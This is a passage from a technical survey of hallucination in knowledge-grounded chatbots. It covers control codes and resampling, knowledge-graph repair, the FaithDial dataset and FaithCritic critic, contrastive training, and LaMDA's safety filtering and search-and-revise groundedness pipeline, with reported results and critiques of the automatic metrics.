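Rashkin and colleagues looked for a way to train on the Wizard of Wikipedia conversations without copying their unsupported remarks. They labeled every human reply in the training data using three automatic checks:

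- **First-person voice:** a word list detects whether the reply contains words such as "I" or "my".
- **Word overlap:** the program calculates the share of the reply's words that also occur in the evidence. It then sorts the replies into a high, a middle and a low third.
- **Entailment:** a classifier judges whether the evidence entails the reply. Neutral and contradictory replies both count as "not entailed".

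Each label becomes a control code, a marker that the model reads before the evidence and the conversation. If $c$ stands for the codes, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, e, c).$$

This is the ordinary loss for knowledge-grounded dialogue with $c$ as an extra input. The model still learns to write "I absolutely love to surf", but when the codes indicate first-person voice and no entailment. When the finished chatbot replies, the developer always supplies the favourable codes (no first person, high overlap and entailed). The model then writes the kind of reply that followed those codes in training.

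Rashkin and colleagues also tried resampling, in which the system draws a reply at random from the model's likely wordings, runs the three checks, and tries again if the reply fails any of them, up to a limit of ten attempts. This needs no retraining, but it works well only if the model produces acceptable replies fairly often. At least one of ten attempts will pass about 65 per cent of the time if each has a 10 per cent chance of passing, and about 97 per cent of the time if each has a 30 per cent chance.

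The tests gave two language models, T5 and GPT-2, the sentence that the human wizard had chosen. For T5 on familiar topics, the share of replies that the classifier judged entailed rose from 45.1 per cent to 74.7 with resampling, 89.0 with control codes and 94.0 with both. On unfamiliar topics, it rose from 44.9 to 94.4 per cent with both methods. In a separate test on T5, the code against first-person voice alone raised the share from 44.4 to 65.1 per cent, which suggests that many of the unsupported statements were personal remarks.

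These scores exaggerate the improvement, because the same measures steer the model and score it. Resampling discards replies that the classifier rejects, so the classifier is bound to approve of more of those that remain. Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that this gives their models an advantage, and they rely more on human ratings. Three raters judged each of 100 replies per system, on a scale from 1 to 5:

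| System | Entailed, according to the classifier | Faithfulness | Objectivity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 45.1% | 3.66 | 2.82 | 4.84 |
| T5 with resampling | 74.7% | 4.14 | 3.82 | 4.77 |
| T5 with control codes | 89.0% | 4.64 | 4.53 | 4.66 |
| T5 with both | 94.0% | 4.42 | 4.30 | 4.82 |
| dodecaDialogue | 70.3% | 4.37 | 3.92 | 4.73 |

The raters confirmed that control codes made replies more faithful, though slightly less relevant. Adding resampling to the codes raised the classifier's score but lowered the human rating for faithfulness. The same problem arose when a contradiction detector chose BlenderBot's replies. The classifier's scores also differed from human ratings for dodecaDialogue, an earlier chatbot without these controls. The classifier scored it 24 points below T5 with both methods, but people rated the two almost equally faithful.

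Rashkin and colleagues also tested the simpler method of training T5 only on human replies that passed all three checks. This left about 12,000 of more than 73,000 examples, yet the classifier judged 91.9 per cent of the resulting model's replies on familiar topics to be entailed. That is a higher share than control codes achieved without resampling, though no human raters assessed this model. The main advantage of control codes is that a developer can change them to get a chattier style from the same model.

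In the BEGIN tests, 30.8 per cent of replies from the control-code model contained unsupported information, compared with 70 per cent for all systems together. BEGIN also showed that automatic checks of this kind, including entailment classifiers, tend to reject supported replies that use very different words from the evidence and to accept unsupported replies that reuse many of its words.

The control-code models' mistakes fit this pattern. One user asked whether the boxer George Foreman had invented the grill he promoted. According to the evidence, Michael Boehm had created the concept, but GPT-2 with control codes replied, "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois". Almost every word of the factual detail comes from the evidence, but the answer is wrong. Another user asked whether the chatbot had ever been snowboarding. With both methods, GPT-2 answered, "yes, it has been in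 a decline since 2007". The "yes" claims a personal experience without using a first-person word, so the word list cannot detect it.

Other replies were supported by the evidence but ignored what the user had said. One user said they had no sense of balance and found even a bicycle hard to ride. GPT-2 with control codes copied its reply from the evidence: "unicycles have also been used in activities similar to mountain biking or trials". This reply would be labelled uncooperative in the five-label audit.

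### Repairing replies with a knowledge graph

Another approach corrects a chatbot's replies afterwards, without changing the chatbot. Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) did this in *Neural Path Hunter* with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl). They first had people examine 1,500 replies from a version of GPT-2 that received relevant triples as input. Most errors introduced something the graph did not support, often a wrong name. More varied wording came with more errors. When GPT-2 always chose the most probable next word, 69 per cent of its replies were faithful, compared with 55 per cent when it drew at random from the 20 most probable words.

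Neural Path Hunter uses a critic to flag names that may be wrong. To train the critic, the researchers corrupted human replies by inserting a different name of the same type or by swapping two names, as in "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo". The system removes each flagged name and searches the part of the graph near the current topic for a replacement that fits. In one conversation about Roald Dahl, GPT-2 generated a reply that listed *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, both by H. G. Wells, among Dahl's books. The system changed the titles to *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

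Among 200 GPT-2 replies that the critic had flagged, people found unsupported content in 97.5 per cent before the repair and 56.5 per cent after. The replies' fluency score fell from 92.5 to 88.5 per cent. This test leaves out errors the critic misses, and in a separate check the critic found only 61 per cent of the unsupported text that people had marked. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RHO (ρ)*, later built graph information into the chatbot itself and re-ranked its replies. Raters judged 82 per cent of those replies faithful, compared with 73 per cent for GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter.

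Replacing names can correct only some errors. In the reply about George Foreman's grill, Michael Boehm's name was already right, and the mistake was the word "yes".

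## Unsupported statements in the training dialogues themselves, 2022

Control codes, resampling and name repair do not change the training conversations. In 2022, Dziri and colleagues measured how many of the human replies in them were unsupported. They then paid people to rewrite several thousand of the conversations to give models better examples to copy.

### Auditing the human replies

The audit covered three collections of conversations. The first was Wizard of Wikipedia, excluding replies for which the wizard had selected no passage. In the second, CMU-DoG, people discuss a film using a section of its Wikipedia article. In the third, TopicalChat, they discuss many subjects using facts from Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. Two students with a background in linguistics labeled 200 randomly chosen replies from the training part of each collection, using the five labels from entailed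 to uncooperative. They agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.83 and 0.89 (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

In Wizard of Wikipedia, 62.0 per cent of replies contained unsupported information. Of all replies, 42.3 per cent mixed it with supported content and 19.7 per cent were wholly unsupported. Only 24.1 per cent were both supported and cooperative. The totals for unsupported information in CMU-DoG and TopicalChat were similar, at 66.5 and 63.9 per cent, but far more replies were wholly unsupported (61.4 and 46.8 per cent).

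Four crowdworkers then labeled another 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, where the passages average 27 words and are quick to check. They found unsupported information in 74.4 per cent of the replies. Dziri and colleagues take this to confirm the result from the smaller sample. But the 12-point gap is too large to be sampling error, so the crowdworkers probably applied the labels more strictly than the linguists did.

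At least half of the unsupported replies in each collection disclosed opinions, feelings or personal experiences. Others brought in outside facts, true or false. In one conversation about time travel, the passage is about how characters change the future by altering the past. The wizard replies that their favourite version is in *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, and that it "breaks zero logical rules".

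### How models amplify the problem

Dziri and colleagues next trained three models on each collection. They used GPT-2, a BART-based model called DoHA that processes the evidence and the conversation separately, and a version of GPT-2 with the control codes of Rashkin and colleagues, which request replies with the features of supported ones. The same two linguists labeled 200 replies from each model. The results for Wizard of Wikipedia were:

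| Replies from | Wholly unsupported | Partly unsupported | Total unsupported | Supported and cooperative | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 66.0% | 15.2% | 81.2% | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| DoHA | 39.6% | 28.9% | 68.5% | 12.7% | 7.1% |
| GPT-2 with control codes | 31.0% | 5.0% | 36.0% | 19.5% | 42.0% |

GPT-2 exaggerated the human habit of making unsupported statements. People usually combined a personal remark with something from the passage, whereas two-thirds of GPT-2's replies had no support at all. When asked what it thought about cinematography, it claimed to be studying the subject and to have practised photography for over 15 years.

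The comparison is slightly uneven because the human replies come from the training conversations, while the models were replying to test conversations. Chance could explain DoHA's difference of 6.5 points but is unlikely to explain GPT-2's 19. GPT-2 also exceeded the human rate on the other two collections, with 81.5 per cent on CMU-DoG and 79.0 per cent on TopicalChat.

Control codes reduced the share of unsupported replies on Wizard of Wikipedia to 36.0 per cent, but another 42.0 per cent were supported yet uncooperative. Most of these copied large pieces of the passage without adapting them to the conversation. The control-code model's replies were both supported and cooperative 19.5 per cent of the time, a higher share than plain GPT-2's but no higher than that of the people in its training conversations. On CMU-DoG and TopicalChat, the codes only lowered GPT-2's rate of unsupported replies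 to about the human rate.

Dziri and colleagues suggest four reasons for the amplification:

- During training, a model predicts each word after reading the human's earlier words. In use, it reads its own earlier words, so one unsupported phrase can lead to more.
- Ordinary training demands a high probability for every human reply, including the bad ones, and this may make it fragile when the data contain errors.
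- A model may give the supported wording the highest probability but still produce something else, because the system draws words at random from the likely ones.
- Models may bring biases from the internet text they read before fine-tuning.

They did not test any of these explanations. The earlier experiments with a knowledge graph fit the explanation about random choice, since GPT-2 was more faithful when it always took the most probable word. But those experiments used different data, so they cannot show how much of the amplification in the audit came from sampling.

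### Rewriting the conversations

The rewritten collection is called FaithDial. Dziri and colleagues edited existing conversations because this is faster than writing new ones and gives two versions of the same reply, one supported and one not. They argue that discarding the unsupported replies would break up the conversations. They picked Wizard of Wikipedia because its passages are short and most of its unsupported replies contain something worth keeping.

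Ten trained crowdworkers did the editing. For each of the wizard's replies, a worker answered a series of questions about whether the passage supported it, and then followed these rules:

- Remove unsupported information and replace it with information from the passage, in new words. Workers could not copy segments of the passage.
- Add content from the passage to a generic reply such as "That's nice".
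- Make an uncooperative reply relevant to what the user said.
- If the passage doesn't answer the user's question, admit this and offer something from the passage instead.

Rewriting a reply can make the user's next message incoherent. In the surfing conversation, the user's question about where the speaker likes to surf no longer made sense, so the worker replaced it with one about waves outside the ocean. The new reply mentions standing waves in lakes and rivers.

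FaithDial has 5,649 conversations with 50,761 turns. Workers changed 84.7 per cent of the wizard's replies and 28.1 per cent of the user's messages. Three new workers then checked 500 of the edited replies and, by majority vote, judged 94.4 per cent faithful. The workers who did the editing had judged only 20.9 per cent of the original replies faithful.

Admissions of ignorance are common in the new data. A linguist examined 45 conversations and found that nearly half contained a question or opinion that could not be answered from the passage. Half of the resulting admissions responded to factual questions about the topic, 30 per cent to personal questions and 20 per cent to opinions. Training on FaithDial therefore gives a model many examples of replies that admit not knowing something and still keep the conversation going.

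### Training a critic on the edits

Dziri and colleagues also used the edits to train a critic. They collected 14,000 original replies that workers had labeled as hallucinated and 20,000 supported replies, which were the rewritten ones and the originals that were already supported. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model often used for classification, to tell the two groups apart given the passage. Both the dataset and the critic are called FaithCritic.

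On held-out replies from the same source, the critic was right 86.5 per cent of the time. On BEGIN, a set of model-written replies it had not trained on, it was right 71.6 per cent of the time. A classifier trained on MNLI, a general collection of sentence pairs labeled for entailment, scored 61.1 per cent on BEGIN, and classifiers trained on Dialogue NLI or DECODE scored just under 60. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 12.8 points on BEGIN, but this is over DECODE, the weakest of the three. The improvement over MNLI is 10.5 points.

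The MNLI classifier also scored a surprisingly high 81.6 per cent on FaithCritic's own test, although it had not been trained on these conversations. The specialized data therefore added about five points on that test and twice as much on BEGIN.

### Contrastive training

Ordinary fine-tuning on FaithDial shows a model only the good replies. Dziri and colleagues added a second objective that also uses bad ones, a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. The model encodes the conversation and evidence together as a list of numbers $c$, and each possible reply as a list of the same length. The supported reply is $x^+$, and $x'$ stands in turn for the supported reply and each of up to eight false ones:

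$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} = -\log \frac{\exp(c^\top x^+)}{\sum_{x'} \exp(c^\top x')}.$$

The product $c^\top x$ measures how well a reply matches its context. The fraction is the supported reply's share of the sum of the exponentiated products, so the loss is small when that reply matches the context much better than the false ones do.

Suppose the supported reply has a match score of 2 and two false replies score 1 and 0. The supported reply's share is $e^2/(e^2+e^1+e^0) \approx 0.67$, and the loss is 0.41. If training raises its score to 4, its share becomes 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07. If it instead swaps scores with the higher-scoring false reply, the loss is 1.41. This loss compares whole replies with one another, whereas unlikelihood training works word by word.

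The method needs false replies that are hard to tell from true ones. Some are original human replies that workers had labeled as hallucinated. The researchers produced others by changing a verb or a name in the passage and giving the altered passage to a model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. In one passage, for example, people in the Middle Ages associated green with merchants and bankers. If sailors replace merchants in the altered version, the model may write a fluent reply about green and sailors that the real passage does not support.

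### Two measurements of the same change

Dziri and colleagues tested versions of the language model T5 on FaithDial's test conversations. FaithCritic labeled all the replies, and three people rated each of 200 replies per model. When people judged a reply faithful, they also scored how cooperative and engaging it was, from 1 to 4.

| Model | Trained on | Unsupported, according to the critic | Unsupported, according to people | Cooperative | Engaging |
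|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Wizard of Wikipedia | 46.5% | 55.8% | 2.97 | 1.72 |
| T5 with control codes | Wizard of Wikipedia | 45.2% | 44.2% | 1.97 | 1.33 |
| T5 with loss truncation | Wizard of Wikipedia | 41.4% | 42.5% | 2.87 | 1.83 |
| T5 | FaithDial | 4.3% | 23.2% | 3.63 | 2.33 |
| T5 | Wizard of Wikipedia, then FaithDial | 2.0% | 20.9% | 3.59 | 2.37 |
| T5 with control codes | FaithDial | 5.7% | 20.8% | 2.55 | 2.10 |
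| T5 with loss truncation | FaithDial | 4.0% | 24.2% | 3.59 | 2.03 |
| T5 with InfoNCE | FaithDial | 1.4% | 19.9% | 3.79 | 2.60 |

Loss truncation ignores training examples to which the model gives a very low probability, on the theory that many of them are faulty.

Changing the training data from Wizard of Wikipedia to FaithDial clearly reduced unsupported replies, but people measured a smaller improvement than the critic did. For plain T5, the share of replies the critic flagged as unsupported fell from 46.5 to 4.3 per cent, a relative reduction of 91 per cent. The share flagged by people fell from 55.8 to 23.2 per cent, a relative reduction of 58 per cent. After the change, people flagged more than five times as many replies as the critic did.

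The critic's accuracy varied between models. Its figures were within about a point of the human ones for the control-code and loss-truncation models trained on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 15 to 20 points too low for all five models trained on FaithDial.

One likely reason is that the critic and the models learned from the same rewrites. Few of the original replies had support, so ten people following one set of rules must have written most of the critic's supported examples. All of its unsupported examples come from the original conversations. A critic can therefore do well partly by recognizing the workers' habits, such as writing "did you know that" or mentioning that the speaker is a bot, without comparing the reply to the passage. A model trained on FaithDial picks up the same habits. The whole-text contradiction detector trained on DECODE seems to have learned a similar shortcut.

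Another possible reason is that the kind of error changed. About half of the unsupported human replies are personal disclosures, such as claiming to be a nurse, which are easy to spot. A model that has stopped making them may still change a detail of the passage, and the critic was trained on fewer errors of that kind. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, a developer who saw only the critic's figures would think the problem was almost solved.

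The critic's scores are also a poor way to choose among the FaithDial-trained models. They put the control-code version last of the five, while human ratings put it second. InfoNCE came first in both, but its human rating was only 3.3 points above plain T5's, or about seven replies out of 200. A third measure, Q², turns the reply into questions and checks whether the passage gives the same answers. By this measure, the new data helped much less, raising plain T5's score from 75.2 to 79.5 out of 100. Dziri and colleagues suspect that Q² misses unsupported details in replies that are otherwise supported.

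The human ratings also show that models still make unsupported statements at a higher rate than their training data contain them. Only 5.6 per cent of the checked FaithDial replies were unsupported, compared with 23.2 per cent of plain T5's replies. Different people made the two sets of judgments, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is similar to the one in the audit, where GPT-2's rate was 19 points higher than that of the human replies. Cleaning the data removed many of the errors, but why models amplify them remains unexplained.

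### Unanswerable questions and conversational quality

The new training data taught models to say when they could not answer a question. On 200 questions that the passage could not answer, people judged 83.2 per cent of the replies from T5 with InfoNCE appropriate, compared with 33.3 per cent for T5 with loss truncation, trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. The two models differ in both data and training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rewriting, but the examples suggest that the rewriting mattered. When a user asked whether the chatbot had considered becoming a paramedic, the model trained on Wizard of Wikipedia claimed to be a nurse working in a hospital. The model trained on the new data said that it was a bot and could not be a paramedic, then described what paramedics do.

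On this test, plain T5's replies were better supported after training on FaithDial, and they were also more cooperative and more engaging. InfoNCE had the highest scores for both cooperativeness and engagement. These scores are averages over only the replies that people judged faithful. Control codes again made replies less cooperative, even when the training data were clean.

The picture is more mixed when the model moves to other conversations. Dziri and colleagues compared T5 trained on FaithDial with T5 trained on each collection's own data:

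| Tested on | Trained on | Unsupported, according to the critic | Unsupported, according to people | Cooperative | Engaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopicalChat | TopicalChat | 95.0% | 71.4% | 3.53 | 2.56 |
| TopicalChat | FaithDial | 59.3% | 41.0% | 3.07 | 2.20 |
| CMU-DoG | CMU-DoG | 95.5% | 68.4% | 3.43 | 1.57 |
| CMU-DoG | FaithDial | 21.8% | 48.4% | 3.29 | 2.14 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Wizard of Wikipedia | 57.9% | 48.0% | 2.96 | 1.39 |
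| Wizard of Wikipedia | FaithDial | 7.7% | 24.2% | 3.54 | 2.78 |

Training on FaithDial reduced unsupported replies on every dataset tested, by 20 to 30 points in the human ratings. It also made replies less cooperative on TopicalChat and CMU-DoG. Dziri and colleagues write that engagement also fell on both, but in their scores it fell on TopicalChat and rose on CMU-DoG.

An example from TopicalChat shows how a reply can be supported but uncooperative. The speakers are wondering why the University of Iowa painted its visitors' locker room pink. The model trained on FaithDial replies that this is interesting, then changes the subject to the highest score in football, from 1916. The evidence supports the claim about the score, but the reply doesn't answer the question. The model trained on TopicalChat replies with a guess that the visiting players are scared of the pink room, which is unsupported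 but stays on the subject.

The critic both overcounted and undercounted unsupported replies in these collections. It flagged more than people did on TopicalChat, but fewer than half as many as people did for the FaithDial-trained model on CMU-DoG.

### Later work with FaithDial

Later researchers have used FaithDial as training data, as a test and as a source of automatic judges. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, trained four models on it and looked for a way to pick the best of several replies without a critic. Their system draws five candidates and outputs the one about which the model is most certain. One measure of certainty is the average log-probability of a reply $s$ with $N$ words:

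$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(s_i \mid s_{<i}).$$

The other measure is agreement among the candidates. An entailment classifier estimates the probability that each pair of candidates entail each other, and the system adds up these probabilities for each candidate. A claim that appears in only one of five candidates lowers that candidate's total.

With the smallest GPT-2 model and random sampling from the most probable words, choosing by log-probability raised the share of faithful replies on FaithDial from 91.2 to 97.6 per cent, while choosing by agreement raised it only to 95.7. Both figures come from FaithCritic, the only judge in the study, so they probably overstate how faithful the replies are. FaithCritic rated far fewer replies faithful on the other collections, where choosing by log-probability raised the share from 38.3 to 50.0 per cent on CMU-DoG and from 14.6 to 16.7 on TopicalChat.

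Certainty was also only weakly related to support, with correlations between −0.27 and −0.07 across the four models and two measures. The results were mixed evidence for the earlier suggestion that choosing words at random causes unsupported statements. For T5, searching for the most probable reply gave a higher rate of faithful replies than random sampling (99.3 against 87.7 per cent), but for the smallest GPT-2 the rate was much lower (66.0 against 91.2 per cent).

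FaithCritic did poorly on text unlike the conversations it was trained on. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) compared automatic judges with human ratings of 544 answers, each based on a relevant passage. FaithCritic's scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.11, while GPT-4, prompted to act as a judge, reached 0.55. The share of an answer's words that also occur in the passage reached 0.50.

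A similar disagreement appeared when Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, tested six chat models on FaithDial. With ordinary decoding, FaithCritic gave the models' replies average entailment scores between 22 and 47 out of 100, while HalluJudge, a language model used as a judge, rated 87 to 92 per cent of the replies faithful. The two scores measure slightly different things, but a gap this large means at least one judge is unreliable for modern chat models. The study didn't train any of the six on FaithDial, so FaithCritic may have penalized them for not sounding like FaithDial's rewritten examples.

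Yang and colleagues were trying to reduce another cost of faithfulness, which is that models given a passage tend to copy it. Their method has the model predict each word twice, once with the passage and once without, and combines the two sets of raw scores:

$$\alpha\,\text{score}_{\text{with passage}} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{score}_{\text{without}}.$$

The weight $\alpha$ grows when the two predictions differ sharply or when the model is more confident with the passage. The passage therefore determines the facts, while the model's usual predictions shape the connecting phrases. A further step favours words closely related to the passage. With Llama 2, the share of replies that HalluJudge classified as faithful rose from 86.9 to 90.8 per cent. Five people compared 200 replies for naturalness and preferred the new method's 1.5 times as often as those from ordinary decoding.

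FaithDial's labels also have limits as a test of detectors. *HuDEx* (2025), a hallucination detector, learned partly from pairs of original and rewritten replies, so, like FaithCritic, it could have learned the workers' style. *VISTA* (Lewis, Perrault and colleagues, 2025) instead had language models break each reply into claims and check them one by one. On FaithDial, DeepSeek-V3 did best, identifying unsupported replies with 81.7 per cent accuracy this way, compared with 55.5 per cent when it judged the whole reply at once. GPT-5 improved from 64.7 to 79.5 per cent.

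Lewis and colleagues also had three linguistics students check 227 replies from FaithDial and three other collections, claim by claim. The students disagreed with the original labels on 26.4 per cent of the replies, mostly because they found unsupported content in replies that the earlier annotators had passed. Of 52 such replies, 34 contained unsupported or contradicted facts, and 18 contained opinions or expressions of uncertainty. The researchers acknowledge that splitting a reply into claims may make people stricter. The 26.4 per cent figure also covers all four collections, so it isn't an error rate for FaithDial alone.

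Some newer tests on FaithDial use a different definition of support. *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression* (2026) uses a version of Anthropic's Claude as the judge and instructs it to accept a factual claim if either the passage or the earlier conversation supports it. FaithDial's own definition counts only support from the passage. Under the newer rule, a chatbot that has already made an unsupported claim could repeat it and pass.

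## LaMDA: fine-tuning one chatbot for safety and groundedness, 2022

The models trained on FaithDial always received a passage to work from. A public chatbot has to find its own evidence and also avoid dangerous advice, insults and dull replies. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022), short for Language Models for Dialog Applications, describes Google's attempt to train one model to do all of this.

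LaMDA comes in three sizes, with 2, 8 and 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Google first trained each model to predict the next word in a collection of 1.56 trillion words, about half of it from conversations on public forums. It then fine-tuned the models in two stages, one for quality and safety and one for groundedness. Workers rated quality, safety and groundedness separately, so the results partly show how training for one property affected the others.

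### The safety filter

Google wrote a list of rules that LaMDA's responses should never break. Some forbid content that could cause harm, such as medical or financial advice and instructions for violence. Others forbid unfair treatment of groups, such as slurs and stereotypes. The rest forbid misinformation, including claims that contradict scientific consensus.

To collect examples, people held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA. Some chatted normally, some raised sensitive subjects, and some tried to provoke it into breaking the rules. Three other workers then judged each of about 48,000 responses. A response counted as safe if, for every rule, at least two of the three saw no violation.

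For quality, workers rated responses from another 6,400 conversations on whether they were sensible, specific and interesting. A sensible response makes sense and does not contradict anything said earlier. A specific response fits its own conversation but not dozens of others, and an interesting one is likely to catch someone's attention.

Google used these labels to train the chatbot to also act as a discriminator, which scores responses. Each training example contains a conversation, a response, the name of a property and the workers' rating, and the model learns to predict the rating. Using one model for both tasks saves computation. The model has already processed the conversation while writing the response, so to score each property it only has to process the property's name and predict one more symbol.

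In use, LaMDA writes several candidate responses to a conversation $x$. The system discards every candidate whose predicted safety is below a threshold, and ranks each remaining candidate $y$ by

$$3\,P(\text{sensible} \mid x,y) + P(\text{specific} \mid x,y) + P(\text{interesting} \mid x,y).$$

Suppose one candidate has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and another has 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. The first scores 3.7 and the second 3.6, so the more sensible but less interesting reply ranks higher. This sum excludes safety, so a reply can't make up for a low safety score by being interesting.

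Like the contradiction filters of 2018 to 2020, this procedure only chooses among replies the model already tends to write. Google therefore also used the discriminator to score 2.5 million turns of conversation from the original training data, kept 800,000 rated safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and fine-tuned the model to write replies like them.

The finished chatbot's answers were often much safer than those of the original 137-billion-parameter model. Thoppilan and colleagues show that the original could give replies such as "Uranium" when asked which essential oils to use for a kidney infection. LaMDA told the user to see a doctor, though it added that essential oils can help soothe an infection.

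### Drafting, searching and revising

To train LaMDA for groundedness, Google needed examples of people checking and correcting claims. Workers went through 4,000 conversations, about 40,000 turns, in which people had sought information from LaMDA. For each response, a worker decided whether it made a claim about the outside world that needed checking. A claim that three workers all knew to be true counted as common knowledge and didn't. For any other claim, the worker researched it and rewrote the response to fit what they found, adding a web address if the information came from the open web.

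The workers did their research with the same toolset that LaMDA uses: a search system, a calculator and a translator. The toolset runs a line of text through all three tools and returns their output. A tool that cannot interpret the text returns nothing.

The model learned two tasks from these examples. In the first, it reads the conversation and its own draft reply, then writes a query. In the second, it also reads the query and its result, then writes either another query or a revised reply. The first word of its output determines whether the text goes to the toolset or to the user. The model continues until it replies to the user or reaches a fixed limit on queries. If the draft gives Rafael Nadal's age as 31 and the search result gives 35, the revised reply should give 35.

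LaMDA drafts a response first and then looks for evidence, whereas the retrieval systems of 2021 found passages before writing. Thoppilan and colleagues chose this order to add groundedness without losing the gains from earlier safety and quality training.

They illustrate the loop with a conversation in which one of them asked LaMDA what it thought of the sculptures of Rosalie Gascoigne:

1. The draft praised the sculptures, preferred the later ones, and added that Gascoigne was "one of the artists that inspired Miró". Thoppilan and colleagues point out that her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s, while they date Joan Miró's active years from 1918 to the late 1960s.
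2. The model sent the query "Miró and Gascoigne" to the toolset. The search returned a few lines from an art gallery's website about how Gascoigne had taken up art late in life.
3. The model repeated the query, which brought up the second-ranked result. This came from the same page and mentioned that she had practised ikebana, or Japanese flower arrangement, before turning to sculpture.
4. The revised reply called her life course inspiring and asked whether the user knew about the flower arranging. It ended with a link to the page.

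Neither search result mentioned Miró, so the evidence neither supported nor contradicted the claim about him. The model dropped the claim because it lacked support, and the same procedure could delete a true claim if the search missed the evidence for it. The revision also removed the model's opinion of the sculptures, which the user had asked about.

LaMDA's revisions often changed the point of a text. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) applied LaMDA's search-and-revise steps to passages that language models had written. The revisions fully preserved the original intent of only 21.3 per cent of LaMDA's own answers to questions in conversation. A passage from another model named the head of an Indian pay commission and gave the years it started and reported, one of them wrong. LaMDA replaced all of this with a remark, beginning "I heard", about the commission's proposals for minimum pay.

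RARR is also the name of Gao and colleagues' own system, which edits a text only where the evidence disagrees with it. In the pay commission example, it only corrected the year. It preserved the intent of 95.6 per cent of LaMDA's conversational answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair, because LaMDA had not been trained to preserve a text. In conversation, a different but well-supported reply may be acceptable.

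### Groundedness, informativeness and citation accuracy

Thoppilan and colleagues use three measures of how well LaMDA's replies rest on sources. Let $N$ be the number of responses, $C$ the number that make claims about the outside world, and $S$ the number whose outside claims known sources support. Then

$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{S}{C}, \qquad \text{informativeness} = \frac{S}{N}.$$

Suppose that 60 of 100 replies make claims about the outside world, and that sources support the claims in 45 of them. Groundedness is 45/60, or 75 per cent, and informativeness is 45/100, or 45 per cent. The other 40 replies, such as "That's a great idea", lower informativeness but don't affect groundedness. If the chatbot made claims about the outside world in only 20 replies, and sources supported those in 18, groundedness would rise to 90 per cent but informativeness would fall to 18 per cent.

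Among replies that make explicit claims about the outside world, citation accuracy is the share that give a source's web address. The measure excludes well-known facts, such as that horses have four legs. If 10 of the 60 replies in the example state only well-known facts, and 30 of the other 50 include an address, citation accuracy is 60 per cent.

Despite its name, this measure does not require the cited page to support the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) introduced two measures that do. Citation recall is the share of statements that are fully supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of citations that support the statements they accompany.

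The instructions for groundedness also differ from its definition, which concerns support. Raters had to check every claim with a search tool and say whether the response was "factually correct". They were to reject anything that was not the general consensus in the search results. In practice, groundedness measures something between support and truth, whereas AIS measures support alone.

### What each stage of training added

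Thoppilan and colleagues tested groundedness on 784 turns taken from Wizard of Wikipedia, with three workers rating each response. They tested safety on 1,458 turns in which people tried to provoke the chatbot. The last column below is calculated from their figures and does not appear in their paper. Dividing informativeness by groundedness gives the share of replies that make outside claims, and subtracting informativeness from that share leaves the replies that make a claim without full support.

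| Model | Sensible | Safe | Grounded | Informative | All replies with an unsupported outside claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, no fine-tuning | 76.6% | 84.8% | 45.0% | 29.2% | 35.7% |
| 8 billion, no fine-tuning | 79.1% | 87.5% | 47.1% | 29.5% | 33.1% |
| 137 billion, no fine-tuning | 80.2% | 88.0% | 57.9% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| 137 billion, quality and safety training only | 92.8% | 94.6% | 67.9% | 50.5% | 23.9% |
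| 2 billion, both stages | 81.8% | 93.8% | 53.0% | 41.8% | 37.1% |
| 8 billion, both stages | 88.0% | 93.5% | 64.6% | 50.2% | 27.5% |
| 137 billion, both stages | 92.3% | 95.2% | 73.2% | 62.3% | 22.8% |

Without fine-tuning, groundedness rose with model size, from 45.0 per cent for the smallest model to 57.9 per cent for the largest. Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that larger models can memorize more uncommon facts. Safety improved by only about three points over the same range, as one would expect from training that imitates both safe and unsafe text. Fine-tuning improved both properties more than size did. The 8-billion-parameter model with both stages of fine-tuning was more grounded than the 137-billion-parameter model with neither.

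The largest model reached 73.2 per cent groundedness and 65 per cent citation accuracy after both stages of fine-tuning. The first stage, training for quality and safety, added 10.0 points to groundedness. The second, training with the toolset, taught the model to search and added 5.3. With around 600 claim-making replies from each version, a 5.3-point difference is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

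The toolset had a clearer effect on informativeness, which rose by 11.8 points. After this second stage, the largest model made outside claims in 85 per cent of its replies, up from 74 per cent, and a slightly higher share of those claims had support. The proportion of all its replies with an unsupported claim therefore hardly changed, falling from 23.9 to 22.8 per cent. In the smallest model, the two stages together raised this proportion slightly, although groundedness improved by eight points.

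People scored far higher than LaMDA on both groundedness and informativeness when they could use search tools, but were less informative than LaMDA when they couldn't. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that these people may be a weak standard, since they had little training and no special incentive to write good replies. If so, skilled people would beat LaMDA by a wider margin.

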